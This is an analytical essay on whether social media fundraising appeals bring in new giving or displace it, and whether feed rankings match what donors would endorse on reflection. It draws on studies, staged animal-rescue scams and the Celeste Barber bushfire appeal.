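Social media appeals seem to be bringing in new donors, based on GoFundMe's 2026 figures. The NonProfit Times reports that 47% of the 1.3 million donations from Facebook were first-time gifts, and that 56% of the 375,000 donors from Instagram were giving for the first time. That is roughly 610,000 first-time gifts from Facebook and 210,000 from Instagram, assuming each first-time Instagram donor gave once.

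"First-time" can mean new to a cause, new to a website or new to giving. Kindler refers to "first-time donors to GoFundMe Pro", which means new to the company's service for nonprofits. A woman who has posted a cheque to her hospice every year for 30 years would count as a first-time donor when she first gave through GoFundMe Pro. So might a charity's existing supporters after it moved its donation page there. The company also reports an average of 123 donors per peer-to-peer campaign who are new to that cause, but they may have given to other causes before.

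Some of the newcomers may have switched from Facebook's own fundraising tools. According to NonProfit PRO's *GoFundMe’s Nonprofit Pages Draw Scrutiny, Prompt Debate About Online Fundraising Practices*, revenue from those tools fell 42% in a year, after Meta ended recurring donations and stopped covering transaction fees. An employee of Classy (now GoFundMe Pro) told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that early data showed people giving to many organisations as well as to individuals. If that is right, many people who arrive from a feed also give elsewhere, and could cut those gifts when they respond to a viral appeal.

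A GoFundMe survey of 1,000 Australians comes closer to measuring new donors because it includes people who say they first gave through GoFundMe. Philanthropy Australia's *Crowdfunding is first experience of giving for nearly a quarter of Australians* reports that 40% of these donors later became more charitable. But they might have started giving anyway, by another route, and the survey has no comparison group of similar people who never saw a crowdfunding appeal.

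Among donors who gave to a nonprofit through GoFundMe Pro for the first time, 16% gave to one again within the period studied, according to The NonProfit Times. This probably understates how many will eventually give again, because donors who first gave in the last month had little time to return, and the figure may miss gifts made elsewhere.

National totals can't show whether viral appeals add to giving or displace it. The number of people giving to nonprofits through GoFundMe rose by nearly 10%, while Kindler acknowledges that participation is falling across the sector. Both would be true if existing donors were moving to GoFundMe. The NonProfit Times' *Giving USA* (2026) puts American giving at $617.2 billion in 2025, up 5.7%. That increase of about $33 billion is twelve times the $2.7 billion that GoFundMe raised for nonprofits in a year, so even if all of GoFundMe's money were new,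 it would be hard to see in the total.

A convincing test would randomly assign people to see an appeal or not, then track all of their giving, on every platform, for a year. GoFundMe could do the random assignment, but it could not track what people give elsewhere.

### How much displacement to expect from a feed

Displacement matters more when the donor valued the losing cause more highly. If an appeal has a displacement rate of *d*, it leaves the donor's giving less valuable overall only if the donor values a displaced dollar more than 1/*d* times as much as a dollar given to the appeal. (This ignores whatever else the donor would have bought with the new money.)

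| Evidence | Displacement rate | Lost by other causes per $100 raised | How many times more valuable the displaced dollar must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deryugina and Marx, upper limit | 16% | $16 | 6.3 |
| Scharf and colleagues, not reliably above zero | 18% | $18 | 5.6 |
| Reinstein, all participants | 37% | $37 | 2.7 |
| Reinstein, gifts to both charities | 80% | $80 | 1.25 |

The first two rows are the better guide to appeals that follow a disaster, and they suggest that most of the money is new. Many viral appeals are for a stranger's surgery or a sick pet, and none of these studies measured displacement for such appeals. Their displacement rate could plausibly fall between the disaster and laboratory estimates, which are far apart.

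Displacement is most likely when donors already support other causes and have a rough total in mind. That describes many visitors to giving sites better than it describes people scrolling through a feed. On the Indonesian site Bagirata, donors seemed to arrive with a sum to divide, so a gift to one worker probably often meant less for another. Someone who gives $20 while scrolling had no such plan. They may spend less on takeaway that evening, or they may remember the gift in December and give a little less then.

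The money may also come from giving that charity records don't cover, such as political donations. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while political donations fell by 18.8%. These percentages have different bases, so they don't give a displacement rate in dollars. But a study that counted only gifts to charity would have recorded the Red Cross increase as new giving, even if some donors would otherwise have given that money to a candidate they cared about more.

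The choice of appeal matters even when all the money raised is new. A feed has room for only a few appeals, and a slot that raised $100 of new money for a dog rescue might have raised as much for a malaria charity. This loss would not show up in studies of displacement, because existing gifts to the malaria charity don't shrink, but the donor might have preferred the malaria appeal.

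## What would a donor endorse on reflection, and how can that be measured?

Suppose Tom sees an appeal for a stranded dog in his feed, watches the video twice and gives $20. If he had spent an evening comparing causes, he would have given the money to the hospice that nursed his mother. A malaria charity would have done more good with it than either. A family behind on its rent, whose campaign the platform had shown to almost nobody, arguably had the fairest claim to be shown to him.

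The dog ranks first by engagement, the hospice by Tom's considered preferences, the malaria charity by benefit to recipients, and the family by fairness to recipients. Considered preferences are the choices a donor would stand by after informed comparison and time to think, and they may include giving less or nothing.

Evidence about one standard can mislead us about another. A feed that ranks appeals for dogs above appeals for malaria nets isn't doing the most good, but it may still serve its users well, because some of them would choose to help dogs however long they thought about it. A feed that served donors perfectly could be unfair to recipients if some donors, on reflection, still preferred to help people of their own race.

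### Two selves behind one account

Recommenders use people's behavior to infer what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even at a company that cares only about its users' welfare. It compares the company to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

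In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views items one at a time. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue, weighing the rest of the session against other uses of the time. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, it gains nothing more, but the user keeps scrolling until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self.

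Let *v* be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and *W* the value of the time it takes. For a user who opens the app at all, the averages are

*items viewed* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*net benefit* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the user went on to see on impulse. Impulse therefore increases viewing but reduces benefit. In the table's example, *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

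| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Tempts the impulsive self more | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |

Both changes double viewing, but one doubles the benefit and the other halves it. A company that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making the original feed more tempting, the benefit falls to zero when viewing reaches 15 items. Beyond that, the reflective self stops opening the app, so the company sees engagement climb steadily until the user suddenly quits.

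Heavy use isn't always a bad sign. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if nothing in the feed is very tempting to the user's impulsive self and all items are about equally valuable. Tempting items can also be more valuable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point and then diverge.

The model counts time rather than money, so applying it to giving takes some care. Tom's second viewing of the dog video may have been pure impulse, yet a recommender would count it in favor of showing the video to more people. His gift may have been impulsive too. But a vivid appeal can also prompt someone to do what they have been meaning to do for months, which satisfies both impulse and considered preference.

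Donors also have less chance to correct their mistakes. People who waste evenings on an app will notice and may delete it, but donors rarely find out when a gift achieves little, because other people live with the result.

### What gift records leave out

The same problem affects donor surplus, because Huang and colleagues' estimate for Qingsongchou takes donors' choices as the measure of what they gain.

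Suppose that an appeal's attraction is the sum of its considered value to the viewer, *c*, and its pull in the moment, *b*. In a standard choice model, a viewer who considers that appeal alone gives with probability

*chance of a gift* = *e*^(*c* + *b*) / (1 + *e*^(*c* + *b*))

For the hospice, let *c* be −3 and *b* be 0. *c* is negative because most viewers would rather keep their money. For the dog, let *c* be −5 and *b* be 2. The sum is −3 in both cases, so about 4.7% of viewers give to each, and an economist would assign both appeals the same surplus. With more gift records, we could estimate the sum more precisely, but we still couldn't separate *c* from *b*.

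The momentary pull *b* probably influences a gift less than a like, because spending money gives people a reason to reflect, though a one-tap donate button may narrow the difference. To separate *c* from *b*, researchers need evidence other than choices made in the feed, such as what people say they want or what they choose in calmer conditions.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

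Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of check on a working feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person both sets mixed in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

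Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, a user would prefer a random engagement-ranked tweet to a random recent one about 52% of the time. For political tweets, users rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower, which lowers that figure to about 45%. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the newest-first list. As in the two-selves model, the ranking greatly increased use but brought little or no gain in what users said they valued.

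The engagement-ranked tweets also expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and left readers angrier (0.27). When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each reader's 20 or so tweets by the reader's own answers, the list became less angry and less partisan, largely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Sorting a feed of appeals this way might similarly drop causes that the viewer finds unfamiliar or uncomfortable.

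The audit did not measure giving, and it excluded advertisements, which many charities use to reach people. It covered the top of the feed at one point in time, for a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The question "Do you want to see tweets like this?" is also awkward for fundraising appeals, because few people want to see starving children while looking for football scores, though some would later be glad they had seen the appeal and given. A recommender trained on such answers could therefore hide appeals that donors endorse.

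A quick yes or no also falls short of a considered preference. Milli and colleagues gave users no new information about the tweets and no time to reconsider, so their result is best read as evidence that engagement is a poor guide even to what people say they want at first glance.

### Six ways to find out

Most tests supply only part of what a considered preference requires, such as information or time.

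Researchers could ask Tom in January which causes matter most to him, then compare his answer with his gifts over the year. No particular appeal would be influencing his answer, but he also wouldn't be giving any money, so he might name whatever sounds worthy. A broad answer like "health" wouldn't show whether he prefers the hospice or the malaria charity. And a gift that departs from his January answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because an earthquake in March would be a good reason to change his mind.

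**Side-by-side comparison** helps people use facts that mean little on their own. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes an experiment with two dictionaries, one with 5,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People offered more for the smaller, intact dictionary when each person saw only one of the two, but more for the larger one when they saw both.

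A similar reversal occurs with charities. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) found that people who saw a single charity were willing to give more if its administrative costs were low, regardless of how many lives it saved per dollar. A low overhead percentage looks good on its own, but a cost per life saved is hard to judge without another to compare it with. A feed shows appeals one at a time, so it probably favours qualities that are easy to judge without a comparison.

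But comparison can also shape the preference it is supposed to reveal. Across ten studies with 9,187 participants, Erlandsson had people judge medical aid projects separately, judge them side by side, or choose one of two. A preference for helping women over men appeared only when people had to choose. This could be a real priority that the other formats hid, or a way to break a tie. Comparison also favours whatever the page displays as a number over considerations without one, such as Tom's gratitude to the hospice.

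**Added information** tests whether a choice rests on a false belief. *The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) found that donors have misconceptions about disaster relief, overheads, splitting gifts between charities, and how local charities compare with foreign ones. Donors also underestimate how much charities differ in cost-effectiveness. Americans surveyed online typically guessed that the most cost-effective charities for the world's poorest people save one and a half to two times as many lives per dollar as average ones, while the median estimate from 45 experts on global poverty was 100 times.

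The Happier Lives Institute (2025), which evaluates charities, estimates an even larger gap. It rates its top five charities, on average, as about 1,000 times as good as the typical charity in a rich country such as Britain, and calculates that people underestimate the difference by a factor of more than 300. This ratio and the previous one measure different things, because this one compares top charities with typical charities in rich countries, while the other compares them with average charities for the poorest. Both ratios depend on judgements about how to measure good done, but a donor who guesses "twice as good" is far below either.

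Correcting donors' beliefs about how much charities differ in effectiveness changes some of their choices. In an online experiment, people imagined dividing $100 between a highly cost-effective charity and an average one, both distributing medicine against mosquito-borne infections in Africa. Of those told that the better charity was 1.5 times as effective, 38% gave it everything. Of those told that it was 100 times as effective, 56% did. The other 44% still split the money, with $40 going to the average charity, so ignorance of the difference explains only part of why people split donations.

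This test is hard to run fairly because somebody has to select the facts. A researcher who supplies a cost per life saved but nothing about the hospice's care for grieving families has already favoured one answer. Some donors may also avoid the exercise. *Evaluation-aversion and obstacles to considering charity impact* raises the possibility that people avoid charities that would make them do cost-benefit calculations. Their choices would then show that they dislike the calculation, not that they reject its result.

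**A delay before giving** allows time for reflection. If a site asked Tom to confirm his $20 the next day and he didn't, he might have changed his mind or simply forgotten. The users who deleted their pledges on the HelpAttack! app within days had at least acted deliberately. A delay also weakens donors' memory of the appeal, including facts that a careful donor would want to use.

**Later satisfaction or regret** shows whether donors stand by a gift. Kleinberg and colleagues propose similar checks for social media, such as asking people how happy they were with a session or how much time they had wanted to spend, then comparing the answers with what they did. A few surveys can help a company judge whether to trust its much larger set of engagement data. But donors can easily be satisfied with a gift they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Tom may feel pleased about giving to the dog because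 he never compared it with the hospice, never learned what his $20 achieved, and likes to think of himself as a sensible donor.

**Approval of a reallocation** measures what donors think of the overall split, which no single donor chose. Researchers would show donors how thousands of gifts were divided among campaigns and ask whether they would move some of the money. But people may answer more freely about other donors' money than about their own, and someone who approves of a fairer split in general may object to losing control of one of their own gifts.

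The tests have different enough weaknesses that we can use each to check the others. Suppose Tom names hospices in January, picks the hospice in a side-by-side comparison, and says in June that he wishes he had given there. Politeness or the format of one question would not easily explain all three answers.

### What happens when people think harder

In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested whether reflection changes how people respond to an individual in need. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 in one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of it to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing hunger. Others had statistics about millions of people short of food in several African countries.

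In one study, half of the 121 participants read a short lesson before the letter, explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In another study, 165 people first did either arithmetic or a task about their feelings, such as naming the emotion they felt at the word "baby".

| Before the appeal | Average gift for Rokia | Average gift for statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
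| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson about specific victims | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

The lesson cut gifts for Rokia by about half and left gifts for the statistical victims almost unchanged. Gifts followed a similar pattern when participants did arithmetic instead of the task about feelings. In another study, adding the statistics to Rokia's letter reduced gifts from $2.38 to $1.43. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberate thought can suppress sympathy for one person but doesn't create sympathy for statistical victims.

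The researchers also considered whether people were just following a hint that they give too much to individuals. In a study of 99 people, half read that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics, and half read that people react less strongly to statistics than to individuals. The wording made no reliable difference to how much they gave.

The experiments don't establish that the lower figure is the considered preference. Small and colleagues say that there is no correct amount to give, and that the only bias is in treating the two kinds of victim inconsistently. People could have removed that bias by giving the higher amount, $2.83, in both cases. Doing a few sums before reading an appeal is also very different from making an informed comparison of causes. Each letter offered only one use for a donation, so the alternative to helping Rokia was keeping the money, not helping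 the other victims.

The effect itself may be fragile. *FORRT's Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, and records it as failed. They found no sign that people give more to an identified victim. If that is generally true, reflection has no extra sympathy to remove. Erlandsson's participants also did not prefer saving fewer identified patients to saving more unidentified ones.

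Reflection can also make people more generous. Small and colleagues cite an experiment on subsidising drugs for people with AIDS. When participants were mentally busy, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness than to other patients. Liberals helped all patients equally when they weren't distracted. Something similar could happen with the diabetes campaigns that raise so little on GoFundMe, if donors first see the illness as self-inflicted and then reconsider. For causes like these, a feed that rewards quick reactions may lead people to give less than they would endorse on reflection.

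### Is choosing a charity like choosing a restaurant?

Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) found in *Impediments to Effective Altruism* that many donors want something other than effectiveness, so better information may not lead them to the most effective charities. The researchers asked 126 people how far various decisions should rest on personal taste rather than objective measures, on a scale from 1 to 7. Charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74). It scored below art (5.68) but well above investments (3.74) and medical treatments (3.42).

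A second study asked about a donor called Mary, who felt an emotional connection to local causes. Participants tended to say that feeding children in Africa would do more good than job training for homeless people in Mary's community, but that she should still give to the job training. They thought she was entitled to choose a charity they believed would do less good.

The researchers then had 401 people imagine putting $250 into either a charity or a stock, using a website that rated 18 options for effectiveness or financial return. Among the investors, 50% picked the top-rated option, compared with 32% of the donors. The gap remained when people had just three options to compare (64% of investors and 46% of donors), so the effort of searching a long list doesn't explain it.

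Donors weren't indifferent to effectiveness, though. They chose the best of 18 charities more often than someone picking at random, who would choose it less than 6% of the time. In further studies, people were more likely to pick the most effective option when the charities worked on similar causes, which suggests that many donors choose a cause by taste and then want their money used effectively within it. Tom may have no interest in comparing hospices with malaria nets but still care a lot about which of two hospices is better run.

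Nearly all of these choices were hypothetical answers to a short survey. They also depended on the role people imagined. When Berman and colleagues asked people to fund one of three medical research departments, those who imagined being president of the research centre followed the effectiveness ratings more closely than those who imagined being private donors. Without ratings, the role made no difference. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) suggest that many people see helping strangers as optional, and so feel no duty to do it in any particular way. In preliminary research, they found that people feel more obliged to be effective when nobody else can help.

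A researcher therefore has to decide whether to ask Tom what he wants to do with his own $20 or what he would do if he were responsible for everyone's. The first question is a better fit for measuring his considered preferences, since the money is his. The second is closer to the decision a site makes when it ranks appeals for millions of people, and donors might reasonably want the site to act more like the president than like Tom.

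### Sympathy, loyalty and the total given

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. That is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to eat more potato chips, but less obviously so for compassion. Someone may reflect carefully and conclude that they want to respond to a child's face without first working out the cost per life saved. The same issue arises with loyalty. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated earlier experiments with 1,403 Americans and again found that people favour their own group and like to spread their gifts. The result shows that these preferences are robust, but it doesn't establish whether they are values or errors.

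The test is what would change the donor's mind. If Tom supports the hospice because he believes local charities always achieve more per dollar, his reason is a factual claim, and evidence could persuade him to give elsewhere. If he supports it out of gratitude, no figure about malaria shows that he is wrong.

Some giving fails by the donors' own standards. Loewenstein and Small describe how people rushed to give blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the need for it had not risen, and a large surplus had to be thrown away. The donors presumably wanted patients to receive their blood. Calling their sympathy misdirected does not imply that sympathy is a bad reason to give.

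List order is another influence that few donors would defend. On Bagirata, workers who were randomly placed at the top of the screen were more likely to receive a gift. A donor might gladly say they gave to a worker because her story moved them, but hardly because her card came first. The order did no harm to donors who cared equally about every worker on the screen, but it did harm those who would have preferred somebody lower down, whether out of sympathy, loyalty or calculation.

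Reflection may also reduce the total amount people give. Small and colleagues mention that people gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog from a ship adrift near Hawaii, and over $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas. The same money could have saved more lives elsewhere, but without the dog or the child, much of it might never have gone to charity. They call this a possible "second best", in which giving is misdirected but larger than any other appeal would have produced.

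In their study, the lesson reduced the average gift for Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36, so the remaining money would have to go to a charity that does about 2.1 times as much good per dollar to leave recipients no worse off overall. Experts think the differences between charities are much larger than that. But the lesson didn't offer people a better charity, and they kept more of their money instead of redirecting it.

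Smaller gifts are plainly a loss for recipients. Judged by people's considered preferences, they could be a gain if people were relieved not to have given on impulse, or a loss if they later wished they had given more. We can't tell which from the size of the gifts, and Small and colleagues did not ask participants afterward how they felt about their decisions.

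## Does the money go where donors would want it to go?

Sometimes we can tell whether a gift did what the donor wanted without running an experiment, because someone deceived the donor or because the donor said what the money was for. Cases of deception are the clearest, since a person who gives money to save a kitten does not want it to go to whoever put the kitten in danger.

### Rescues staged for the camera

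In a staged rescue, someone harms an animal or puts it in danger, then films themselves saving it. Asia for Animals' *Spot the Scam* (2024) reports that the Social Media Animal Cruelty Coalition, a group of 29 animal protection organisations, collected 1,022 links to such videos over six weeks from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X. Some videos showed a large snake wrapped around a cat or a dog. Others showed mother cats lying wide-eyed and motionless while their kittens tried to feed, and vets who reviewed the footage suspected that someone had drugged the cats. In about 21% of the links, or roughly 215, the makers asked viewers for donations, usually through PayPal.

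Davis (2026), in *How Fake Rescue Content Is Harming Animals and Deceiving The Public*, describes a Virginia man who allegedly tortured cats and posted hundreds of videos of them to get money from viewers. The videos presented one cat as having cancer and only days to live, but it turned out to have a fractured skull and spine and several broken ribs.

The coalition counted 572 million views. Asia for Animals attributes them to all 1,022 links. Lady Freethinker, an animal charity in the coalition that supplied 417 of the links, attributes them to only 605, the same number that other members supplied. If Lady Freethinker is right, those 605 videos averaged about 945,000 views each. Neither count measures how much money viewers sent.

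There is some direct evidence that recommenders help these videos spread. Lady Freethinker reports that 22% of the links appeared as suggestions, without the researchers searching for them. However, spending weeks looking for staged rescues leads the software to recommend more of them, so an ordinary user may see far fewer. The 22% figure also doesn't measure what share of the videos' views came from recommendations.

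Engagement ranking may also encourage people to make the videos. Popular ones can earn thousands of euros, according to Euronews (2023), so a maker can profit from attention even if nobody donates. If a viewer comments to warn others that a rescue is fake, a recommender that predicts comments may show the video to more people. Davis therefore urges viewers to report these videos without commenting on or sharing them.

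Most viewers don't seem to object to staged rescues. *The viewer doesn't always seem to care* (Harrington, Elwin and colleagues) studied 241 YouTube videos that showed clear cruelty and strong signs of staging, including one with more than 100 million views. It found little evidence that viewers disliked the videos, and viewers varied in whether they realized the rescues were fake. If people react to a staged rescue much as they would to a real one, a recommender can't use their reactions to tell the two apart.

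The platforms' rules forbid much of this material. In March 2021 YouTube banned staged rescues that endanger animals, and in early 2023 Meta banned fake rescues, according to Animals Asia's *Spot the Scam* (2024). The videos that remain are therefore failures of enforcement as well as ranking. Lady Freethinker's *Animal Cruelty Goes Viral* (2026) lists 188 links to fake rescues among the 1,657 links to animal cruelty that four researchers logged in May and June 2026. That is far fewer than the coalition's 1,022, but it is not evidence of a decline, because the researchers were looking for every kind of cruelty and did not have time to log everything they found.

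The evidence on displacement suggests that some people who donate to fake rescuers would otherwise have given nothing, so the coalition's coordinator, Nicola O'Brien, probably overstates the loss in arguing that every such donation is one less for genuine organisations. Either way, the donation pays for the harm the donor wanted to end.

### The wrong foundation

Donors can also choose the wrong charity when nobody has staged anything. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, BuzzFeed News reported that people who wanted to support the Black Lives Matter movement had been choosing the Black Lives Matter Foundation, a small California charity with no connection to the movement. The foundation's stated aim was to bring police and communities closer together, which many of the protesters did not want. Employees of Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies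 had pledged about $4 million to it through workplace giving before the mistake was discovered and Benevity, whose software handled the gifts, withheld the money.

The name is enough to explain this mismatch. Ranking charities by popularity could have made it worse, because each time someone picks a charity by mistake, it moves up the list, and the next donor sees a familiar name near the top. Benevity now shows new donors a list ranked this way, but there is no public evidence that one misled donors in 2020. Either way, past donations are a poor safeguard against a mistake that many people make independently.

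### A$51 million for one fire service

In early January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, the comedian Celeste Barber opened a fundraiser on Facebook called "Please help anyway you can. This is terrifying." Her target was A$30,000, according to Il Globo. The appeal raised A$51.3 million, according to Australia's charity regulator, the ACNC. More than a million people gave an average of about A$50 each.

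The page named a single recipient, a trust that supports the volunteer brigades of the Rural Fire Service in New South Wales. Barber had not contacted the trust beforehand. As the total grew, she told her followers on Instagram that she would make sure some of the money went to Victoria and South Australia, to the families of people who had died, and to wildlife.

*In the matter of the New South Wales Rural Fire Service* (McGregor-Lowndes and Hannah, 2020) explains why that was impossible. Donors paid the PayPal Giving Fund, a charity that passes donations on to other charities, and accepted its terms by clicking a button. Under those terms, a donor's choice of charity was only a recommendation. The PayPal fund followed the recommendation and sent everything to the fire service's trust. The trust's deed then controlled the money and allowed spending on the brigades' equipment, facilities,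 training, resources and administration.

The trustees asked the state's Supreme Court what they could do with the money, and said they wanted to honour the intentions of Barber and the donors as far as the law allowed. Australian Emergency Law (2020) explains that trustees who follow such advice have met their legal obligations. On 25 May 2020, Justice Michael Slattery advised that they could not give money to other charities, to fire services in other states, or to help animals. They could support injured firefighters and the families of those killed, and pay for volunteers' health training, trauma counselling and courses. He reached this result partly by reading "resources" in the deed to include human resources.

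The ruling settled only what the trustees could lawfully do. The judge held that donors should be taken to have intended to pay on the published terms, whatever they hoped would happen to the money. Few people who give A$50 in an emergency read a trust deed, so this legal intention may differ a good deal from what they would have chosen on reflection.

Donors' comments on the Facebook page are mixed evidence of where they wanted the money to go. Many said what they were giving for, and some mentioned news reports that the trust might be unable to share the money as widely as people expected. Anyone who gave after reading such a report had at least accepted that risk, but others may have seen only a celebrity's post and photographs of burning houses.

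The money achieved part of what Barber had promised. In a July 2020 letter, the NSW Rural Fire Service & Brigades Donations Fund (2020) told the state parliament that it had allocated A$90 million in public donations. Of this, A$20 million was for grants of A$10,000 that any brigade could request, and about A$15 million was for volunteers' welfare, including a lasting fund that could help the children of firefighters who had died. The trust received more than A$100 million that year and kept it in one bank account, so nobody can trace what Barber's donors paid for.

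The trust may have been able to use all the money. According to a comment submitted to a parliamentary inquiry, the service has more than 2,000 brigades and 70,000 volunteers. Divided equally, A$51 million comes to about A$25,000 per brigade or A$730 per volunteer, which is not much for people who need trucks and breathing equipment. The total is 1,700 times Barber's target, mainly because the target was so modest. The stronger argument for a mismatch is that families living in tents needed help more urgently, and some donors thought they were helping those families.

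### Did Facebook's ranking cause the problem?

Facebook's feed probably made the appeal larger, though no public record shows how many donors came through a ranked post and how many came from the news or Barber's own followers. The PayPal terms and the trust deed, not the feed, restricted how the trust could spend the money, and they would have done so however donors had heard of the appeal.

The appeal's popularity made the problem harder to correct. On 6 January, about three days after the appeal began, the fire service suggested that Barber close it and open another for the wider group she wanted to help. According to the trust's letter, which cites Barber's submission to the inquiry, this did not happen, out of concern that the appeal would lose momentum.

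The concern was reasonable, because a new page would have started with no reactions, shares or running total. The old page's lead in the feed and with donors was tied to the page rather than the cause, so Barber could not transfer it to a new page.

A new page could still have been better for donors even if it raised less. For example, if donors valued a dollar for the wider group 1.5 times as much as a dollar for the brigades, the new page would have served them better as long as it raised more than two-thirds of what the old one went on to collect. Nobody knows how donors valued the two or how much a new page would have raised.

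Where donors want their money to go can also depend on how much has already been raised. Someone who gave to Barber's page when it had raised A$40 million was adding to a far larger sum than someone who gave at A$10,000, though both were supporting the brigades. A donor might sensibly want to help the brigades if they are short of money and bereaved families if they aren't. Barber's page let people give only to the brigades, and a feed that ranks posts by past reactions keeps sending people to it.

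### What donors said afterwards

David Shoebridge, a member of the state's upper house, proposed a bill that would let the trustees spend money from the appeal on wider relief. Barber (2020) supported it in her submission to the committee that examined the bill. The committee also invited the public to comment online. Of the 162 responses, 75 opposed the bill, 70 supported it and 17 were neutral or undecided (NSW Parliament, *Report on the online questionnaire*, 2020).

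Both sides appealed to what donors had wanted. Opponents argued that the page had clearly named the fund, that people who wanted to help animals or families could have given to other charities, and that changing a gift's purpose afterwards would make people reluctant to donate again. Supporters thought donors had expected the money to reach fire victims. One supporter, who said the fire service deserved respect, wrote that they "would not have given" had they known where the money would go.

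That comment, from one respondent, is the most direct expression of regret in the questionnaire. Respondents chose to take part, some lived outside New South Wales, and the questionnaire had no question about whether they had donated or where the money should have gone in the first place. Someone could believe that families needed the money more and still oppose a law that changes a charity's purpose after people have given. The nearly even split is therefore weak evidence about donors' preferences.

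The court left individual donors free to sue if they believed they had given for a different purpose. Hardly anyone goes to court over A$50, so a lack of lawsuits would be weak evidence that donors had no regrets. A survey of about 1,000 of the million donors, chosen at random, would have been a far better test, because it could have estimated the share who regretted their gift to within about three percentage points.

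None of the studies described so far asked people who gave through a social feed whether they were later satisfied with their gift or regretted it. The deleted HelpAttack! pledges are the closest evidence, but people may delete a pledge for reasons other than regret. The share of donors who regret giving to ordinary viral appeals is therefore unknown.

### Would donors agree to share the surplus?

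If an appeal raises more than it needs, a site could in principle pass the surplus to other appeals. *Redistributing Funds across Charitable Crowdfunding Campaigns* (Brucato, Abouzied and Blauvelt, 2017) uses records of 228 completed campaigns and 7,935 donors to calculate what this would achieve on LaunchGood, a crowdfunding site focused on the Muslim community.

The software moved money between campaigns so that as many as possible would reach their goals. Every version had three rules: a campaign that had succeeded in reality could not fail after the money was moved, no donor could pay more than they had actually given, and money could move only between campaigns that overlapped in time. The versions differed in where the money could come from and where it could go.

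| How the software could move money | Campaigns reaching their goal |
|---|---|
| Not at all (what actually happened) | 85 (37%) |
| From any campaign to any other | 180 (79%) |
| From failed campaigns to any other | 175 (77%) |
| Only among campaigns the donor had supported | 109 (48%) |
| As above, also keeping the donor's order of preference | 99 (43%) |

The site could therefore more than double the number of successful campaigns if it ignored donors' choices. The gain was much smaller when the software could move money only among campaigns the donor had already supported, mainly because 83% of donors had supported only one. In the last row, the software also had to keep each donor's order of preference. If a donor had given more to one successful campaign than to another, both in dollars and as a share of the campaign's goal, the software could not reverse that order.

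Surpluses matter very little in these results. The version that took no money from successful campaigns still produced 90 of the 95 additional successes. Nearly all of the gain came from taking money from campaigns that were going to fail anyway and concentrating it on those that could still reach their goals. This makes sense on a site where a campaign that misses its goal gets nothing. It makes much less sense for medical appeals, where a patient who can keep the money still benefits from raising half the cost of a treatment.

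The most aggressive versions also produced results that few donors would endorse. One campaign was only about $800 short of its $26,000 goal. Because the software counted every completed campaign equally, whatever its size, it let this one fail and used its money to complete several cheaper ones. Both versions that respected donors' choices saved this campaign. Brucato and colleagues point out that a site could choose a different objective, but someone would still have to decide what donors' money should achieve.

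Brucato and colleagues simulated different levels of consent by picking donors at random to agree, without asking any donors whether they would accept this. When money could go to any campaign, consent from 10% of donors produced almost half of the possible improvement. But real consent wouldn't be random. People who give to strangers may agree readily, while a patient's relatives almost certainly would not, and relatives often provide most of the money.

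Brucato and colleagues expect donors to resist if a site moves their gifts without asking, especially if they feel attached to the campaign they chose. They suggest asking in advance, or moving money only within a theme that the donor has agreed to support. DonorsChoose does something similar when a classroom project fails to reach its goal, letting donors pick another project or leave the choice to the site or the teacher. This works for a single cause with projects that staff have checked, but it doesn't show that donors would share the surplus of a successful appeal.

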